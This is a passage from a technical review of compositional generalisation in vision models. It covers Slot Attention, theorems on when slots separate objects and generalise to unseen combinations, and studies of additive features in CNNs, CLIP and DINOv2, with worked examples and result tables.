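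In each round, the network computes a score $M_{i,j}$ for how well feature $i$ matches slot $j$, and converts the scores into shares:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{i,l}}}$$

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each feature add up to 1, and a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. If a feature from a red pill has scores of 4, 1 and 1 for three slots, the best-matching slot gets 91% of it and the other two get 4.5% each. Each slot then averages the features, weighted by its shares, and a small network updates the slot from this average. All the slots use the same update network, so any slot can represent any object, and a user can change the number of slots after training.

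The decoder draws each slot separately, producing a colour $x_k$ and a mask score $m_k$ at every pixel. It blends these drawings with a softmax, the same formula that produced the shares:

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_k \tilde m_k\, x_k, \qquad \tilde m_k = \frac{e^{m_k}}{\sum_l e^{m_l}}$$

The masks let the decoder draw one object in front of another, which an additive decoder cannot do. Suppose the back ball has a brightness of 0.6 and a mask score of 2 at some pixel, and the front ball has a brightness of 0.8 and a mask score of 6. The front ball gets 98% of the weight, so the pixel's brightness is about 0.8. If the front ball moves away and its score there drops to −4, the back ball's weight rises from 2% to almost 100%. The back ball's contribution to the pixel has changed even though its slot has not, so the decoder is not additive.

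Locatello and colleagues trained this autoencoder only to reproduce pictures. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, its grouping of pixels into objects scored 98.8 out of 100, compared with 60.4 when an ordinary network replaced Slot Attention. A good grouping shows that the decoder draws each object from one slot, but the slot may still contain information about other objects that the decoder ignores.

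### One slot per pixel

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved when each slot must describe exactly one object. They impose two conditions on how images arise from the true latents. For a scene $z$, let $I_k(z)$ be the set of pixels that change when slot $k$ changes slightly. Compositionality, in their sense, means that these sets never overlap:

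$$I_k(z) \cap I_j(z) = \emptyset \quad \text{for } k \neq j$$

Every pixel then depends on at most one slot. This rule applies to each scene separately, so a pixel can belong to different slots as objects move.

The other condition, irreducibility, prevents a single slot from holding two separate objects. It uses the rank of a set of pixels, which is the number of independent ways they can change when the slot changes. However one divides the slot's pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$, the ranks must satisfy

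$$\operatorname{rank}(S_1) + \operatorname{rank}(S_2) > \operatorname{rank}(S_1 \cup S_2)$$

A ball that moves in two directions has a rank of 2. If both movements are visible in both its upper and lower halves, the left-hand side is $2 + 2 = 4$, and the condition holds for this division. Two independently moving balls that shared a slot would fail the condition, because each has a rank of 2 and together they have a rank of 4.

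The theorem assumes that the model is smooth and invertible, has as many latents as the true process, and has a decoder that also satisfies the one-slot-per-pixel rule. Under these assumptions, each learned slot must contain all the information about one object and none about the others, which Brady and colleagues call slot identifiability.

The proof works by counting latents. In an example with two balls, each ball has two coordinates, and the model has two slots of two numbers each. If one slot drew half of each ball, it would need four numbers, because each half reveals both coordinates of its ball, but it has only two. Moving some of this information to the other slot would make some pixels depend on both slots, which the rule forbids.

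This theorem covers the case of two motionless balls that vary only in brightness, which the theorem on additive decoders had to exclude. A decoder with one slot per pixel cannot use the balls' average brightness and their difference in brightness as its latents, because each of these quantities affects both balls.

Brady and colleagues also define a score for violations of the rule, the compositional contrast:

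$$C = \sum_{n} \sum_{k<j} \left\| \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\| \left\| \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\|$$

Here $f_n$ is the value of pixel $n$. The contrast is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. Among 180 small networks trained on artificial vectors with different weights on the contrast, those that reduced both the contrast and the reconstruction error separated the slots well.

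Training large image networks on the contrast takes a lot of computation, because the contrast contains derivatives and training has to differentiate it again. The group therefore only measured it in three existing kinds of model, including Slot Attention, on pictures of two to four sprites. Models with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error tended to separate the objects better. Their slots still held some information about other objects, possibly because each slot had 16 numbers to describe a sprite with only five factors.

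### From training scenes to all combinations

Brady and colleagues assumed that training covers every combination of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues require only a slot-supported training set, in which each object takes every possible combination of shape, colour, size and position. This is the same condition as compositional support in the proof for known latents, so a training set without blue pills again fails to meet it.

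Theorem 1 shows that the slots still separate on such a training set, provided that it is also convex, meaning that if two scenes are in the set, so is every scene on the straight line between them in latent space. A diagonal band, in which the two objects always have similar latents, is convex, but the L-shaped set that Lachapelle and colleagues used is not. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem for additive decoders allows more general training sets. Theorem 1 also requires the true process to meet both of Brady and colleagues' conditions, and the decoder to obey the one-slot-per-pixel rule on the training scenes.

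A decoder could follow that rule on every training scene and still let one slot distort another slot's object in a new combination. Theorem 2 therefore also requires the decoder to be additive, and proves that it then draws every recombination of slots correctly. The proof is close to the one by Lachapelle and colleagues.

Assuming additivity adds no restriction here, since every smooth process in which each pixel depends on only one slot is already additive. The one-slot condition also excludes occlusion from the theorems. When one opaque ball partly hides another, pixels on the border between them depend on both balls, even though each pixel shows only one.

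The encoder is a separate problem. Ordinary training makes it invert the decoder only on training pictures, and variational autoencoders had already shown that encoders can misplace unseen combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues add a compositional consistency loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left\|\hat g(\hat f(z')) - z'\right\|^2$$

where $\hat g$ is the encoder, $\hat f$ is the decoder and $z'$ is a recombination of slots from training pictures. Theorem 3 states that if the reconstruction error and the consistency loss are both zero, and the earlier conditions hold, then the whole autoencoder separates the objects in every recombination.

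### Training the encoder on recombined slots

Training with the consistency loss has four steps:

1. Encode two training pictures.
2. Build a new set of slots by taking each slot at random from one picture or the other.
3. Decode the new set into a picture.
4. Encode that picture, match the resulting slots to the ones from step 2, and penalise any remaining difference.

The matching is necessary because the encoder may return the slots in a different order. The group also had to normalise the latents, as training otherwise became unstable.

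This procedure needs no real images of unseen combinations, because the model generates its own. It therefore depends on Theorem 2, since if the decoder generated new combinations incorrectly, the encoder would train on the wrong images. In the experiments, the group introduced the consistency loss only after 100 or 150 passes through the data, depending on the model.

Two source pictures are enough for scenes with two objects. With three or more slots, at least two must come from the same picture, so some combinations may never arise. Drawing each slot from a different picture would fix this. Choosing slots at random can also produce impossible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds. Wiedemer and colleagues expect more complex images to need a better sampling method.

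### The test on two sprites

The group trained their models on 100,000 pictures of two sprites, each a triangle or a square, on a black background. In training, the two sprites always had similar sizes, hues and heights. They differed more in the test pictures. The group shifted one sprite sideways by half the picture's width and removed pictures in which the sprites came too close, so neither hid the other.

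The training set did not strictly satisfy the convexity condition of Theorem 1, because shape is discrete. The sideways shift also violates the condition, because it wraps around at the edge of the picture and splits the permitted positions into two separate regions.

As Theorem 3 predicts, a plain additive autoencoder identified the slots in unseen combinations best when both losses were lowest. The compositional contrast also fell during training, although the objective did not include it.

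They then changed Slot Attention one step at a time. To make the decoder additive, they replaced the softmax with a mask for each slot that does not depend on the other slots. The table shows R² on familiar and unseen combinations. Identifiability measures how well a regression can predict each sprite's true latents from its matching slot.

| Version of Slot Attention | Identifiability, familiar | Identifiability, unseen | Reconstruction, familiar | Reconstruction, unseen |
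|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss, fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone barely improved these scores, with gains smaller than the variation between runs. The group then tested the decoder without the encoder's errors on unseen pictures. For each unseen picture, they found two familiar pictures that each contained one of its sprites, encoded them, and combined the two relevant slots. From these latents, the additive decoder reconstructed the unseen combinations well and the softmax decoder did not. In the full model, the encoder's errors kept this improvement from showing in the scores.

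Standard Slot Attention starts from random slots, so the same picture can produce different latents on each pass. This makes the consistency loss hard to minimise. Fixing the starting slots raised the reconstruction score from 0.79 to 0.92, but it removes the random start that Locatello and colleagues relied on to vary the number of slots.

The table does not include a version with both the consistency loss and a softmax decoder, so it cannot show whether the loss needs an additive decoder in practice. The scores also cover only successful runs. Wiedemer and colleagues wanted to study what happens on unseen combinations, so they inspected the pictures and kept the runs in which Slot Attention had separated the sprites on familiar ones. A user would first have to obtain such a run for the scores to apply.

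### Why the encoder is harder to constrain

Restricting the decoder can make it generalise. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) proves why it is difficult to restrict the encoder directly instead of training it on invented pictures. For an additive decoder, the restriction is that all mixed second derivatives between slots are zero. This is the same for every dataset, and a designer can build it into the network or add it as a penalty.

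The inverse of an additive decoder has no such simple form when there are many more pixels than latents. The paper proves that if the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latents, the encoder's first and second derivatives at a given image can take almost any values. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, enough for up to 23 latents. The derivatives are restricted only along the directions in which real images vary, and those directions are unknown for unseen combinations.

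This theorem does not rule out that training could lead an ordinary encoder to a solution that generalises. In the paper's experiments on realistic synthetic images, encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on unseen combinations and needed pretraining on much more data to improve. For models with a suitable decoder, searching for each image's latents or training the encoder on recombined scenes improved generalisation without extra data.

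### Objects that affect each other

Real objects cover each other, cast shadows and reflect each other, so a pixel often depends on several of them. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024), a later paper led by Brady, drops the assumption that objects don't interact and makes a comparative one instead: "Parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts". For example, a car can move without changing the street behind it, but moving only its front half would destroy the car.

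The paper measures complexity by derivatives:

- **Order 0:** no pixel responds to both slots, as Brady and colleagues required in 2023.
- **Order 1:** both slots can affect a pixel, but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other. This is additivity.
- **Order 2:** one slot can change how the pixel responds to the other, but all third derivatives that involve both slots are zero.

Interaction asymmetry requires interactions between slots to be of order $n$ at most, while any division of a single slot into two parts must leave an interaction of order $n+1$ between them. Images then have the form

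$$f(z) = \sum_k f^{k}(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

The first sum is an additive decoder. The second contains products of latents from different slots, such as $z_1 z_2$, each multiplied by a fixed image $c_\alpha$.

The paper proves two theorems for $n$ up to 2 and conjectures that they hold for higher orders. The first applies to a smooth, invertible model that reproduces the training data and has interactions between slots of order at most $n$. Such a model must separate the true slots on the training set if that set is suitably connected and certain derivatives are independent. The second theorem extends the separation to every recombination, as long as interactions in both the model and the true process are of order at most $n$ everywhere.

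To see why a product term can still generalise, suppose that a lamp of brightness $u$ lights a ball of shininess $r$, and one pixel shows $ur$. Training includes scenes with both values at 0.2 or 0.4, and scenes with one value at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. The additive rule predicts

$$0.18 + 0.18 - 0.04 = 0.32$$

for $u = r = 0.9$, but the correct value is 0.81. The four scenes with values of 0.2 and 0.4 reveal the interaction:

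$$0.16 - 0.08 - 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.04 = c \times 0.2 \times 0.2$$

so $c = 1$. The additive rule therefore falls short by $1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, and adding this gives 0.81.

Occlusion does not have this form at any order. Over one range of positions, the front ball covers a given pixel, and changing the back ball's brightness has no effect there. Over another range, the pixel is uncovered and the effect is a nonzero constant. In the formula, this effect can depend on the front ball's position only through a polynomial, and a polynomial that is constant over one range is constant everywhere. The same argument rules out a shadow that moves across another object and leaves the rest of it unchanged. The theorems therefore resolve the objection for some smooth interactions, but not for the most common ones in photographs.

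The experiments use a transformer decoder, which is more flexible and does not enforce the formula. Each pixel draws information from the slots according to attention weights. If $A_{l,k}$ is the weight of slot $k$ at pixel $l$, the interaction penalty adds up the products $A_{l,j}A_{l,k}$ for all pairs of slots, and is zero when each pixel uses only one slot. A second penalty, taken from the variational autoencoder, discourages the model from using more latents than it needs.

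In the table, "grouping" measures whether the slot with the most influence on each pixel matches the true object, and "single slot" measures how strongly that slot dominates the pixel. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Model | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: single slot | CLEVR: grouping | CLEVR: single slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, slots drawn separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
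| Transformer, interaction penalty | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, latent penalty | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The transformer with both penalties separated objects about as well as Slot Attention, without a special encoder. Most of the improvement came from the latent penalty, and the interaction penalty made grouping on CLEVR worse when used alone. Slot Attention's higher single-slot score on CLEVR comes partly from its decoder's failure to draw the reflections of one object in another, which the transformer did draw. None of these tests used unseen combinations, and the paper leaves how to enforce its conditions on them in practice to future work.

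### Unseen colours and rotations of one object

None of these theorems covers the pill test, which recombines properties within one slot. Montero and two colleagues ran this test on Slot Attention in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), and the model still largely succeeded.

They trained it on Shapes3D without pills in the second half of the hue range, and on dSprites without hearts in half of the rotations. They also made a dataset of 960,000 pictures of pentominoes, the 12 shapes that five equal squares can form when joined edge to edge, and withheld half of the rotations for four of the shapes. For the pentominoes they used a simplified model with one slot, which draws the shape and ignores the background. The table compares the squared pixel errors with those of a Wasserstein autoencoder, one of the types that failed in 2022.

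| Withheld combination | Slot model, training | Slot model, test | Wasserstein autoencoder, training | Wasserstein autoencoder, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: pills in half of the hues | 1.63 | 9.76 | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| dSprites: hearts in half of the rotations | 1.50 | 3.06 | 7.10 | 14.20 |
| Pentominoes: four shapes in half of the rotations | 1.11 | 2.15 | 5.30 | 10.55 |

On Shapes3D, pictures with an error below 20 usually look the same as the original, so Slot Attention drew the withheld pills convincingly. The researchers suggest that it succeeded because the network receives explicit information about position and draws each object separately. The comparison changes the whole architecture, so it does not show which of these matters.

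Slot Attention did worse on the hearts. It seemed to recognise the shape and rotation but drew the heart badly. This is not apparent from its error of 3.06, since the group considered errors below about 10 on dSprites hard to see. The dip in a heart covers only a few pixels, so drawing it badly adds little to the error.

The researchers suspected that the network had never learned to draw the dip at the withheld angles, because no other shape in dSprites has one. They tested this idea with pentominoes, which all consist of straight edges and right angles, so a network can learn those details at every rotation from the other shapes. The one-slot model drew the withheld rotations well, while the Wasserstein autoencoder failed on the same data. The slot model could also draw shapes that were missing from training. Its test error was 2.63 with three new shapes and 6.37 with six.

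Although the model drew well, its latents did not describe shape consistently. A probe trained to name the pentomino from the latents was right for 97.7% of familiar pictures but only 49.9% of the withheld combinations. The model may therefore recombine edges and corners without coding shape separately from rotation. The researchers ran each test with a single random seed, after preliminary runs had shown little difference between models.

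### Slots compared with ordinary vision encoders

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested recognition in richer scenes. They rendered pictures of three to six objects in three styles and generated about 42 questions for each picture. They counted each full combination of properties, such as shape, size and material, as one object, and reserved a fifth of the possible objects for testing. The training sets used progressively smaller shares of all possible objects, but each contained 40,000 pictures.

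They compared DINOv2, a pretrained vision encoder that represents each image as 256 vectors, with DINOSAURv2, which uses Slot Attention to compress DINOv2's features into seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then took the vectors or slots as input and answered the questions. The table shows accuracy on unseen objects, first with DINOv2's features and then with slots.

| Pictures and share of objects in training | Two-layer reader | Five-layer reader |
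|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, 80% | 69.5% → 76.5% | 85.4% → 82.5% |
| CLEVRTex, 40% | 58.8% → 71.1% | 70.3% → 73.3% |
| CLEVRTex, 20% | 50.0% → 55.6% | 55.4% → 55.5% |
| Super-CLEVR, 10% | 60.9% → 60.6% | 68.1% → 64.6% |
| Super-CLEVR, 1% | 49.7% → 50.9% | 51.7% → 52.1% |
| MOVi-C, 80% | 57.5% → 58.5% | 60.0% → 59.2% |
| MOVi-C, 20% | 51.4% → 53.0% | 54.0% → 54.0% |

Slots helped most when the reader was small. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in the harder tests, but with the five-layer reader their advantage on the hardest training sets was at most 0.4 percentage points. With that reader, DINOv2 did better on the easiest sets but used more computation. On the easiest Super-CLEVR set, it needed about 1.5 times as much computation as the slots to match them and three times as much to beat them by 3.5 points. A second pair of encoders, based on SigLIP2, showed the same trends.

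Having fewer vectors does not explain the benefit of slots. When the group compressed DINOv2's features to seven vectors with an ordinary attention layer, accuracy was usually lower than with the uncompressed features. Grouping the features into seven clusters was much worse. Slots did have another advantage, because the group trained a separate DINOSAURv2 on the images in each training set, which gave it additional training on relevant images.

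The variety of training objects mattered more than the number of pictures. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 pictures from the most varied set as with 40,000 from the next most varied.

The group also replaced the image features with the true properties of every visible object. On CLEVRTex, a sufficiently large network reading these properties answered nearly all questions about unseen objects after training on 80% of the possible objects, but its accuracy stayed below 80% after training on 20%. With the smaller training set, perfectly separated objects and properties were not enough, because the network reading them also failed to generalise.

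## Additive structure in the features of recognition models

The theorems on additive decoders apply only to images that are sums of other images, so they do not cover a picture of a blue pill, which is not the sum of a picture of blue and a picture of a pill. A recognition network only has to classify the colour and the shape. It first turns the picture into a feature vector, which could still be the sum of a vector for blue and a vector for pill.

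### Object categories and viewpoints

In an early study, *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) looked for the conditions under which networks handle unseen pairs of category and viewpoint. They trained convolutional networks to name both, using photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable (iLab-2M, with six categories and six viewpoints) and their own realistic renderings of five car models in city streets (Biased-Cars, with five viewpoints). In two further datasets of handwritten digits, the digit's position or size replaced viewpoint.

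Each dataset forms a square grid of pairs. The group withheld one pair from every row and column for testing, then trained networks on increasing shares of the remaining pairs. They kept the number of training images constant (3,400 for Biased-Cars and 70,000 for iLab-2M), so training on more pairs meant using fewer images of each.

On all four datasets, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose substantially as training covered more pairs, while accuracy on new images of familiar pairs fell somewhat. The group tested whether accuracy on the unseen pairs rose only because larger training sets contained viewpoints closer to the withheld ones. They built training sets that started with the closest viewpoints and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy still rose, so a closer match to the training viewpoints cannot explain the improvement.

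Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on unseen combinations of the two than a single network with shared layers. The shared network did equally well or slightly better on familiar combinations. Size does not explain the difference, because two separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a widened shared network. Camposampiero and colleagues later found a similar advantage for separate networks.

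Madan and colleagues explain both results by what individual units respond to. Let $a_{ij}$ be a unit's average activity for category $i$ and viewpoint $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $i^*$ is the category that activates the unit most, $\hat a$ its average activity for that category and $\bar a$ its average for the others, then

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - \big(\max_j a_{i^*j} - \min_j a_{i^*j}\big), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

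$S$ measures selectivity for the category, $I$ measures invariance to the viewpoint, and $\Gamma$ is the specialisation score. If a unit's activity for a Ford Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 1 and averages 0.9, while its average for other cars is 0.1, then $S$, $I$ and $\Gamma$ are all 0.8. A unit that responds only to a Thunderbird seen from the front has a $\Gamma$ of 0 and would not help recognise one from the side. For units that prefer a viewpoint, the score is calculated the same way with category and viewpoint swapped.

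The median specialisation score rose as training covered more pairs, and it was higher in the separate networks. These experiments varied the training set and the architecture, and either could have affected specialisation and accuracy independently. The matching trends therefore do not prove that specialised units improved accuracy.

Specialised units are the simplest case of additive features. If some units depend only on the category $c$ and the rest only on the viewpoint $v$, the feature vector is

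$$(g(c), h(v)) = (g(c), 0) + (0, h(v))$$

Vector-based autoencoders are designed to give each factor its own block of numbers. Linear factorisation is more general, because the vector for a category and the vector for a viewpoint may both use all the units.

### Ideal words

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for such sums in CLIP. CLIP turns a caption into a vector $u$ and an image into a vector $v$, and the inner product $u \cdot v$ scores how well they match. To label a picture of a coloured shape, a user can encode one caption per label, such as "a photo of a red cube", and choose the caption with the highest score. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, this takes 100 caption vectors. If each caption vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, 20 concept vectors can replace them.

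Encoding "red" alone does not give the best concept vector, because the encoder processes each caption as a whole and the other words affect the result. Trager and colleagues instead average over the grid of captions. With $u_{ij}$ as the vector for colour $i$ and shape $j$, they calculate

$$u_0 = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i,j} u_{ij}, \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_j u_{ij} - u_0, \qquad u_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i u_{ij} - u_0$$

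and call the resulting concept vectors ideal words. The ideal word for red is the average of the ten "red" captions minus the average of all 100.

To see why this works, suppose that every caption vector is exactly $a_i + b_j$, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the averages over colours and shapes. The "red" captions average $a_{\text{red}} + \bar b$. Subtracting $u_0 = \bar a + \bar b$ leaves $a_{\text{red}} - \bar a$, and the same steps give $b_{\text{cube}} - \bar b$ for the cube. Adding them to $u_0$ recovers the caption:

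$$(\bar a + \bar b) + (a_{\text{red}} - \bar a) + (b_{\text{cube}} - \bar b) = a_{\text{red}} + b_{\text{cube}}$$

The user can add $u_0$ to each colour vector in advance, which keeps the total at 20. Trager and colleagues prove that these averages give the closest additive approximation in squared distance when the captions do not add exactly. Exact additivity is a strong condition. The ten colour vectors sum to zero, and so do the ten shape vectors, so exact additivity requires all 100 captions to lie in a space of at most $1 + 9 + 9 = 19$ dimensions.

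Averaging weakens meanings that belong to one particular combination. The group gave Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works from CLIP text features, the prompt "a photo of a green house", for which it tends to draw a greenhouse. When they replaced the prompt's features with a sum of ideal words, calculated from the 20 captions that combine five colours with four objects, it drew houses painted green. If one coordinate stands for "greenhouse" and is 100 for that caption and 0 for the other 19, its overall average is 5. In that coordinate, the ideal word for green is $25 - 5 = 20$ and the one for house is $20 - 5 = 15$, so the sum is $5 + 20 + 15 = 40$ instead of 100. The group also found that captions fitted an additive structure less well when they included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple".

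### What additive captions imply

CLIP models the probability of a caption given an image as proportional to $e^{u \cdot v}$. If the caption vectors add, then

$$e^{(u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}) \cdot v} = e^{u_{\text{red}} \cdot v}\; e^{u_{\text{cube}} \cdot v}$$

so the model treats colour and shape as independent once the image is known. Trager and colleagues prove the converse too, provided that the image vectors span the whole space. Classification needs less. If the most likely colour for an image is the same whichever shape the caption names, and the most likely shape is the same whichever colour it names, then the additive approximation leads to the same label as the full captions.

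Independence is a reasonable assumption for a picture of one object, but not for a picture of a red cube beside a blue pill. The captions "red cube" and "blue pill" should both score higher than "blue cube" and "red pill". With additive captions, however, every image vector satisfies

$$s(\text{red cube}) + s(\text{blue pill}) = s(\text{blue cube}) + s(\text{red pill})$$

where $s$ is the score. The two correct captions cannot both beat the two swapped ones, however good the image encoder is. The structure that makes recombination easy for one object therefore prevents binding when there are two.

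Trager and colleagues tested ideal words on two datasets. MIT-States contains photographs, each labelled with one of 115 adjectives and one of 245 nouns. UT Zappos contains photographs of 12 types of shoe with 16 attributes. The table gives accuracy for the whole pair, then for the adjective or attribute alone, then for the object alone.

| Label vectors | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per pair | 7.7%, 16.2%, 47.8% | 12.4%, 17.1%, 55.7% |
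| Separate captions for each word | 10.0%, 19.3%, 49.3% | 8.4%, 10.3%, 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5%, 21.4%, 50.8% | 10.8%, 19.2%, 55.3% |

On MIT-States, 360 ideal words did better than the 28,175 captions they approximate, and also beat separate captions in every column. But calculating the ideal words required all 28,175 captions, so the experiment shows that the captions can be compressed, not that a few of them would be enough to predict the rest.

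A retrieval experiment came closer to testing recombination. The task was to find a photograph of one particular garment in a described setting, given five other photographs of it. For a shirt, the group took the text vector for "a person wearing a shirt" in that setting, subtracted the average image vector for shirts and added the average for the particular shirt. This method scored 37.0 out of 100 on a measure of how high the right photograph ranked, compared with 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each garment. The subtraction can help only if changing the shirt shifts the vector in roughly the same way in every setting.

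Some of the additivity comes from the wording of the captions. In an untrained text encoder, captions that shared words already formed a roughly additive pattern. The pattern appeared only after training for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words.

### More images or more combinations

Images have no shared words to create such a pattern, so additive image features must have another source. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch to find out when these features arise. They used two factors with $n$ values each and combined each value with $k$ values of the other factor, so training covered $nk$ of the $n^2$ pairs. With ten digits in ten colours and $k = 4$, a network is trained on 40 pairs and has to generalise to the other 60.

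To test the effect of quantity, they used three values with one partner each and increased the number of images fourfold. Accuracy on unseen pairs remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This test could hardly have succeeded, because if red objects are always cubes and blue ones always pills, a network can label both factors correctly from colour alone, and more pictures of the same pairs would not correct this. A fairer test on MPI3D gave each value two partners, and more images did not help there either.

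Coverage made a large difference. In both rows below, the networks trained on 60,000 images of coloured digits.

| Partners per value | ResNet-50, unseen pairs | Vision transformer, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Accuracy also rose when the group increased the number of values per factor, which agrees with Madan and colleagues' results on viewpoints and Sethi and colleagues' results on image generators. Low coverage affected some factors more than others. With three values per factor and two partners per value, accuracy on digits fell by about 78% for unseen pairs, while accuracy on orientation in another dataset fell by 3%.

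### Readable features and additive features

Uselis and colleagues then trained a linear probe on these networks' features for images of every pair, including the withheld ones, to check whether each factor was readable. They also used R² to measure how well sums of concept vectors reproduced the features. The results fell into three phases.

| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy of probe trained on all pairs | Additive structure | Network's accuracy on unseen pairs |
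|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | below 80% | little | about chance |
| About 25–75% | about 100% | emerging | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, both factors are fully readable but the network still misclassifies many unseen pairs. An example with two-dimensional features shows how this can happen.

| Features | Red cube | Blue cube | Red pill | Blue pill |
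|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable but not additive | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.8, 2) |
| Additive | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the first row, a probe trained on all four combinations can separate red from blue at a horizontal value of 0.4. A probe trained without the blue pill would put the boundary at 1, halfway between the red objects and the blue cube, and would classify the blue pill as red. With the additive features, the same boundary classifies the blue pill correctly. A high score from a probe trained on every combination therefore does not show that the features will support recombination.

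### Why two partners per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues arrange the training pairs in a ring to prove that two partners per value are enough when features add exactly. With ten colours and ten shapes, colour 1 appears with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on until colour 10, which appears with shapes 10 and 1. This gives 20 training pairs and leaves 80 unseen.

Every value appears equally often, so the average feature over the 20 pairs equals the average over the whole grid. Subtracting it leaves 20 equations of the form

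$$u_i + w_j = \text{known vector}$$

for the 20 unknown concept vectors, $u_i$ for colours and $w_j$ for shapes. The paper describes these equations as independent, which is not quite right, because adding any vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every equation true. But the centred colour vectors must also sum to zero, and this settles the matter.

The final step separates the colour part of a new feature from the shape part. For this, the theorem assumes that the original concept vectors span $2n - 1$ dimensions, or 19 here, because additivity alone is not enough. For example, if a red cube has the feature 0, a blue cube and a red pill both have 1, and a blue pill has 2, the features add perfectly but no probe can distinguish the blue cube from the red pill.

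It also matters that the training pairs form a single ring. If they formed two separate rings, one with the first five colours and shapes and one with the other five of each, each value would still have two partners, but the pairs would fail Dong and Ma's connection condition. A classifier could then use an object's shape to decide which half of the colours to choose from, and so get unseen pairs wrong.

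The group applied the same calculation to pretrained models. They estimated concept vectors from pairs in which each value appeared with two partners, then used these vectors to classify the remaining pairs. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one factor. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on size, shape and orientation. No model reached the perfect scores that exact additivity would give.

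They also trained ordinary probes on increasing shares of the pairs. The next table gives the accuracy of a linear probe, then of a small network with two hidden layers, on unseen pairs from FunnySprites, a set of irregular shapes they designed.

| Pretrained features | 25% of pairs | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59% → 55% | 67% → 65% | 75% → 75% | 79% → 82% |
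| ResNet-50, DINO | 60% → 67% | 71% → 80% | 76% → 88% | 80% → 92% |
| Vision transformer, DINOv2 | 68% → 70% | 78% → 83% | 84% → 91% | 86% → 95% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 61% → 64% | 70% → 74% | 75% → 79% | 76% → 84% |

Even with 93% of the pairs in training, no linear probe scored above 86%. A small network reached 95% on the DINOv2 features, so those features contained information that a linear probe could not use. With 25% of the pairs in training, the small network had a much smaller advantage over the linear probe, and on one model's features it did worse. Pretraining helped, but the probes still needed varied combinations in their training data.

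### Does recombination require additive features?

The proof above goes from additive features to recombination. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same three researchers ask what features must look like if recombination succeeds. They keep an encoder fixed, train a linear readout on the features of some combinations, and impose three requirements:

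- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some feature vector that the readout would classify as that combination.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies all combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Divisibility requires the feature vectors to have at least $k$ dimensions when there are $k$ factors, however many values each factor has. In one dimension, for example, one boundary for colour and one for shape split the line into at most three segments, which is too few for the four combinations of two colours and two shapes.

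The main theorem covers $k$ factors with two values each. Under all three requirements, the features must be additive, and the change from red to blue must be at right angles to the change from cube to pill. The permitted training sets can be either all those with $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half the total, or all those that consist of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single factor. With two factors, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

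The two-factor case shows why. If training continues long enough, gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the closest points on its two sides. The blue cube is the only blue example in one permitted set and the blue pill is the only one in another, so each lies at the edge of the margin in its own set. Stability requires the same boundary for both sets, so the blue cube and the blue pill must be equally far from it, and the same goes for the two red objects. The colour score therefore does not depend on shape.

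The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. For this to hold in every permitted training set, for both colour and shape, the four features must form a rectangle. A rectangle's opposite sides are equal and parallel, so each feature is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, and its right angles make the colour and shape directions orthogonal.

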